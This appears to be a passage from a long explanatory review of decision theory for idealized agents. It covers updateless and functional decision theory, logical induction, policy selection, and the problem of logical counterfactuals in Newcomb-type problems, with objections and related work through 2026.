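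This gives the intended answers if the agent starts with suitable weights for the two theories, but Slepnev didn't say where the weights should come from in general. The agent also has to keep those weights after it has calculated the digit. It then pays for a benefit in a world it can prove impossible, which is harder to accept than paying for a benefit it would have received if a coin had landed differently.

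*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) still described policy selection and logical counterfactuals as directions for future research. In 2016 MIRI researchers published logical induction, a computable method that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and refines these probabilities over time. The probabilities are prices in an imaginary market where programs bet on statements. No program that runs efficiently can make unlimited profits in this market while risking only a limited amount. The prices can therefore reflect mathematical patterns long before there is a proof, which is part of what Wei Dai had wanted from his mathematical intuition module.

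Better probabilities don't make an agent updateless about its own calculations. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives an example in which an agent chooses between 5 and 10 dollars. The agent knows whether a certain bit is 0 or 1, while a far more powerful predictor considers both equally likely. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large reward, provided the predictor expects it to take the 5 when the bit is 0. With a reward of 1,000 dollars, taking the 5 when the bit is 0 and the 10 when it is 1 is worth (5 + 1,010) / 2 = 507.50 dollars on average. But an agent that knows the bit is 0 takes the 10. The predictor expects this, so the agent never gets the reward. It also takes the 10 when the bit is 1, so it averages 10 dollars.

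Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, combined logical induction with an early choice of policy. The agent runs the logical induction market for a short time and uses its prices to choose a policy, which specifies how to use the prices from a much longer run. In the agent simulates predictor problem, the early prices don't yet reflect the prediction, but they can reflect the fact that the predictor responds to the policy, so the agent chooses to take one box. If the predictor fills the second box whenever it is at least 95 percent sure that the agent will take one box, the agent can do so slightly more than 95 percent of the time and take both boxes otherwise, collecting the extra 1,000.

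An agent using the same method pays in counterfactual mugging when the early market can't yet calculate the mathematical fact. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent learns to take the 10 because it occasionally tries other policies and so corrects false beliefs about them. It fails a version of Troll Bridge in which the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses as one of these experiments. The market eventually runs long enough to produce the argument against crossing, however slowly the agent increases the time it allows for the early choice.

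Demski called the method a "dirty trick" because it has no principled rule for how early to choose. A short run leaves more facts undecided, so the agent can handle predictors and mathematical coins that are easier to compute. But its beliefs are less reliable. Critics have since asked how an agent that knows so little could understand its own values, and whether its makers should want it to keep updating at least until it knows more than they do.

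An early choice may also make bargaining harder. In the 10-dollar game, an agent can commit to demanding 9 before examining its opponent. It gains if the opponent examines it and gives in, but if both agents commit this way, both get nothing. Demski thought agents using his method might cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each with a probability slightly higher than it expects from the other. He noted that this isn't an equilibrium, because each could gain by cooperating a little less. He also expected the results to change considerably if the agents chose their policies after different amounts of calculation.

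## Whether a provable implication says what would have happened

An agent that chooses its policy early still adopts only one policy and must evaluate the others. Evaluating each one requires a logical counterfactual, a claim about what would follow if a fixed computation returned something other than what it does. Much of the disagreement between substitution, ambient control and proof search is about what makes such a claim correct.

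English has two kinds of conditional that are easy to confuse. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody killed Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is true only if another assassin was ready. We judge the first by reasoning from what we know about the shooting, and the second by imagining that Oswald didn't kill Kennedy and asking what would have happened next.

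A provable implication is closer to the sentence with "did". If agent() returns 1 in the five-and-ten problem, then PA proves that agent()==2 implies world()==0. Few people would conclude that the agent would have received 0 if it had returned 2, since world() is written to return 10 in that case.

### Changing a model or inferring from a supposition

On one view, a counterfactual is the result of changing a model. Substitution changes the text of world(), and Yudkowsky's 2009 theory changes a node in a causal graph. Statisticians use the same operation. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) describes a situation with a set of equations that determine its variables. To suppose that a variable has a certain value, one deletes its equation and writes the value into the others. If the variable would have had that value anyway, the other variables keep their values. This property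 is called consistency.

Substitution is consistent in this sense, but so are rival ways of doing it, and someone still has to decide which calls to replace. Suppose the agent takes one box in world2(), where the predictor is the separate program agent2(). Substituting one box gives 1,000,000 whether we replace only the visible call or both calls. Substituting two boxes gives 1,001,000 if we replace only the visible call and 1,000 if we replace both.

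On the other view, which ambient control and proof search share, a counterfactual is whatever the agent can infer from the supposition. Nobody has to mark where the decision matters, but the supposition may contradict the agent's own code, which is among the premises. Most of the effort therefore goes into blocking bad inferences, for example with a limit on proof length or the chicken rule.

Inference can also mislead when there is no contradiction. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) imagine a rational agent who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. Someone who learns that she took the $1 should infer that she had a good reason, perhaps a stranger nearby who was paying $1,000 for $1 bills. It doesn't follow that taking the $1 would have made her rich. If there was no stranger, it would have left her poorer.

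*Embedded Agency* has an example of the opposite mistake. An agent almost always takes the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It infers that if it goes right, it is probably insane and other bad things will follow, so it goes left. Because there is a small chance of damage, the question "what if I go right?" has a definite answer, but that answer is useless for choosing a path.

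Each view has an example that supports it. In Troll Bridge, an agent that edits the world program holds the consistency of PA fixed and crosses safely, while the proof-searching agent infers that crossing leads to disaster and doesn't cross. In world2(), an agent gets the million if it infers the connection, but only 1,000 if it edits just the visible call.

Nesov gave a third answer in *Controlling Constant Programs*, under the heading "Against counterfactuals", arguing that only the actual outcome needs a value. If the agent takes one box, then world2()==1000 contradicts the definitions of the programs, so that statement doesn't describe another world. The apparent value of the alternative is a by-product of the agent's proofs.

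This answer avoids having to explain what an impossible world would be like, but it makes it harder to say what is wrong with a spurious proof. The implication is true, and the agent receives the payoff it proved for its action. The natural complaint, that a different program would have received 10 instead of 5, compares the results of changing the agent. Nesov's answer removes counterfactuals from the statement of the problem, but people still use them to judge how well the agent did.

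### Soares and Fallenstein's comparison

In 2015 Soares and Fallenstein compared graph intervention with proof search. They wanted a precise definition of the best available action, even if no computer could calculate it. They used the philosophers' term "counterpossible" for a counterfactual whose premise is logically impossible.

Some counterpossibles seem to make sense. Many computer scientists believe that P differs from NP, which means roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Much of the internet's encryption relies on such problems. The claim that this encryption would fail if P equalled NP seems right, and it would still seem right if someone proved that they differ. In formal logic, however, anything follows from a falsehood, so if P differs from NP, then P equalling NP implies that the encryption would hold as well as that it would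 fail.

Soares and Fallenstein's main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

The graph approach to updateless decision theory intervenes on a node for the output of agent(), much as Yudkowsky's 2009 theory does. The intervention changes both players' moves, so the agent calculates that it gets 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, and it cooperates.

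This approach can fail when an opponent does what the agent does 80 percent of the time and the opposite otherwise. The correct graph connects the opponent's action to both agent() and a source of randomness. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and defecting has one of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. But a procedure that detects only exact copies of the agent would miss the connection to agent(), and defecting would have the higher expected payoff in the resulting graph.

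Even with a procedure that finds such opponents, the agent needs a rule for how a change in one computation affects others. The effect is fairly clear for a program that explicitly copies the agent 80 percent of the time, but much less clear for a program that correlates with the agent without ever mentioning it, or for an opponent who relies on a rough model of the agent.

Proof search doesn't need a graph. In the game between identical agents, Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm goes through the outcomes from best to worst, looking for a proof that some action leads to each one. It finds no proof that either action leads to a payoff of 3, then finds a proof that cooperating leads to 2, so it cooperates. The algorithm needs a halting oracle, which Soares and Fallenstein accepted because they meant the algorithm as a definition.

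The algorithm can recommend Med for a program that always returns Low, although High is better. Soares and Fallenstein found this troubling, even though the algorithm avoids the mistake when it reasons about itself. It also has difficulty with chance because it looks for a proof of one definite outcome.

Intervention and proof search can each handle the other's difficult example. Intervening on the output of the Low program correctly gives 3, 2 and 1 for the three actions. If the world program spells out the 80 percent rule and returns the average payoff, a proof searcher can derive 1.6 and 1.4. Proof search can find the dependences that someone has to supply for intervention, but it doesn't distinguish them from implications that hold only because their premise is false.

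Soares and Fallenstein endorsed neither method. They suggested that an agent in a world with chance should calculate expected utility given that agent() returns a certain action, but this condition has probability zero for any action the agent doesn't take. They asked which laws of logic would be violated if a deterministic program returned something else, and what would happen to other programs. They weren't sure these questions have a meaning, or that a general answer exists, but they still thought an ideal decision theory seemed to need one.

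### Intervention in functional decision theory

Two years later, Yudkowsky and Soares built functional decision theory on intervention. In this theory, an agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would be best. When it considers an output, it changes everything in its model that depends on that output, causally or not.

Like Yudkowsky in 2009, they illustrated this kind of dependence with distant calculators whose displays depend on the same sum. They contrasted this with coincidence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours don't depend on each other in this way, because buying a green one in Paris wouldn't change the colour of the one in Tokyo.

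Ideally, the agent would have an operation that takes any logical statement, true or false, and returns the probabilities that would hold if it were true. Yudkowsky and Soares didn't know how to define this operation. They asked for a graph of the dependences instead and applied Pearl's method of intervention to it. The agent chooses the action a with the greatest

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

P stands for the agent's beliefs, G for the graph, x for the agent's observations and V for the utility. "do" stands for Pearl's intervention, applied to the node for the output of the agent's decision function. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time, setting the node to "one box" gives an expected utility of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. Setting it to "two boxes" gives 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000.

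The intervention cuts the node off from whatever the agent knows about its own output, so the agent doesn't combine "I return 2" with a proof that it returns 1, which rules out spurious proofs of this kind. But G now contains the connections that Nesov had wanted the agent to discover. Pearl had explained how to learn causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody had done the same for logical dependences. Yudkowsky and Soares called this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory, and didn't know whether Pearl's framework could solve it. In a footnote, they mentioned colleagues who hoped to condition on false logical statements directly, which would make the graph unnecessary.

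They pointed out that people already reason about impossible suppositions. Mathematicians discuss what would follow if there were only finitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, although either this claim or its denial is probably a contradiction. The comparison is limited because nobody knows which of the two is false, whereas an agent may have already worked out its own decision.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed the paper for a journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He knew of no good model for supposing something mathematically impossible. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they accept every consequence, including a contradiction, and then reject the supposition. If functional decision theory treated its suppositions this way, taking two boxes would imply that the second box was empty, held a million and held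 a round square.

Cutting the arrows in a graph avoids that result, but it doesn't answer Schwarz's objection about probability. The agent presumably stays certain of the axioms of arithmetic while it supposes that its function returns something other than what those axioms imply. It is then certain of some premises and also certain that one of their consequences is false, so its degrees of belief break the ordinary rules of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares had appealed to a theorem by the decision theorist James Joyce that assumes those rules.

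Another objection concerns whether changing the function's answer to one decision problem also changes its answers to others. Schwarz imagined a man who is sure that having children would make him miserable. His father probably faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. Intervening on the function changes the father's decision as well as the son's, so if the theory advised against children, the man might never have existed. He would rather exist, even miserably, so under the theory he should have children.

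Schwarz suggested replacing the impossible supposition with a possible one, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar idea, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They objected that the predictor has examined the agent's real function, so the agent would also have to imagine that this function had behaved differently.

Schwarz's suggestion works if the predictor examines whoever turns up, since a different kind of agent would then have led to a different prediction. It doesn't work in world2(), where agent2() is a fixed piece of text, because replacing agent() with a program that takes two boxes leaves agent2() unchanged. The supposition is no longer contradictory, but someone still has to decide whether to change agent2() too.

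### Proving which programs to change

The March 2012 post *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* described a way to use proofs for that decision. Its agent has a Simulator that runs programs, a Correlator that tries to prove them equal, and an Executive that divides the work between the two and returns the best action it finds.

In the comments, the post's author described a simpler agent without a Correlator. It evaluates the world program and, whenever a function takes too long, writes an unknown in place of its result. For world2(), let a stand for the agent's own answer and x for the prediction. The evaluation leaves the formula

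(1,000,000 if x = 1, otherwise 0) + (1,000 if a = 2, otherwise 0).

The agent assigns some probability q to x = 1 and treats it as independent of a. Taking one box then has an expected value of 1,000,000q, and taking both has an expected value of 1,000,000q + 1,000, so the agent takes both. The author identified this agent with causal decision theory.

If a Correlator proves that `agent2()==agent()`, the agent can substitute `a` for `x`. The formula then gives 1,000,000 for one box and 1,000 for two, so the agent takes one box. In the post, the Executive still looks for proved implications between actions and outcomes. But an agent could use proofs only to determine which programs return the same output, and then calculate the payoffs by substitution.

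This mixed method would remove the difficulty with disguised copies, as long as the agent can prove that they are copies. The agent also wouldn't derive payoffs from a false premise, so a spurious implication couldn't lower the value of an action.

Finding the equalities remains difficult. One commenter asked how comparing source code could show that f()+g() equals g()+f() when the agent is too weak to run either function. The author proved that addition is commutative by comparing the code of recursive definitions, but conceded that the agent would have to construct and compare programs that don't occur in the world program. A general theorem prover would find more equalities, but it might also prove what agent() returns. Unrelated programs that return the same value would then look like copies, as they would under Dmytry's similar suggestion.

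The method also doesn't help when a predictor has only a rough model of the agent, because there is no equality to prove. And its results depend on how the problem is written. If the world program calls the same function for both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even the agent without a Correlator treats the two calls as one unknown and cooperates. It defects, as causal decision theory normally recommends, only if the second player's function has a different name.

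The post also expressed optimism about the agent simulates predictor problem. It assumed that the predictor has almost the same code as the agent but less computing time, and that the Executive starts with low limits and raises them gradually. The Correlator should then prove that the agent and the predictor give the same answer before the Simulator works out the prediction, and the agent would take one box. The post didn't prove this, and a proof would have to show that the two programs' different limits don't affect their answers.

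### Work from 2025 and 2026

Philosophers are still developing their own accounts of counterpossibles, as in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026). In the standard theories, which go back to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, a counterfactual is true if its conclusion holds in the most similar possible worlds where its premise holds. An impossible premise holds in no possible world, so every counterpossible counts as true. Timothy Williamson has defended this result, while others add impossible worlds to the theory. For an agent that has to rank its actions, the standard result is as unhelpful as the empty implications of PA. Impossible worlds would help only with a rule for which of them are most similar to the actual world, and choosing that rule is much like deciding what to change in a model.

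Researchers who study learning agents have used conditional probabilities instead. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that predict their own actions along with everything else they will observe. Such an agent doesn't need to read anyone's source code. It starts out favouring universes with short descriptions, and a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. It therefore expects similar agents to act alike, and cooperates with an identical copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

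This is an advance on the 80 percent opponent, because the agent can learn how closely another agent resembles it without proving that they are equal. But the agent is still reasoning from a supposition. Meulemans and colleagues show that their agents' predictions become accurate if the true universe is among their hypotheses. However, an agent can test only its predictions about actions it takes, so it may never correct a mistaken belief about an action it avoids.

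Their agents choose the action that would be the best news, as evidential decision theory recommends. Yudkowsky and Soares object to this rule, citing the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Because smoking is evidence of the lesion, an agent that follows the rule may give up smoking for no benefit. They think the agent should hold the lesion fixed when it considers smoking, but let the prediction vary with its choice in Newcomb's problem.

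*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) challenges that distinction. It moves in steps from the smoking lesion to Newcomb's problem and asks critics of causal decision theory where they begin to disagree. In one step, the lesion affects the person's decision rule instead of their desire to smoke. The paper argues that functional decision theory should recommend smoking here too, because the choices of other people with the same decision function don't affect the smoker. In the standard Newcomb's problem, the paper recommends taking both boxes. The disagreement is then again about whether the prediction should change along with the decision, which a formal method of intervention can't settle.

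Updateless decision theory has also moved from proofs to probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents would keep their way of deciding over time. Earlier work used agents that had to prove their actions met some standard, and Löb's theorem was an obstacle. For agents that maximise expected utility, the paper sketches positive results that cover several versions of updateless decision theory. An agent that keeps its way of deciding also keeps its way of evaluating counterfactuals, even if it is a bad one. The mistake in the five-and-ten problem can also be stable, because more thinking doesn't correct it, as *Embedded Agency* points out.
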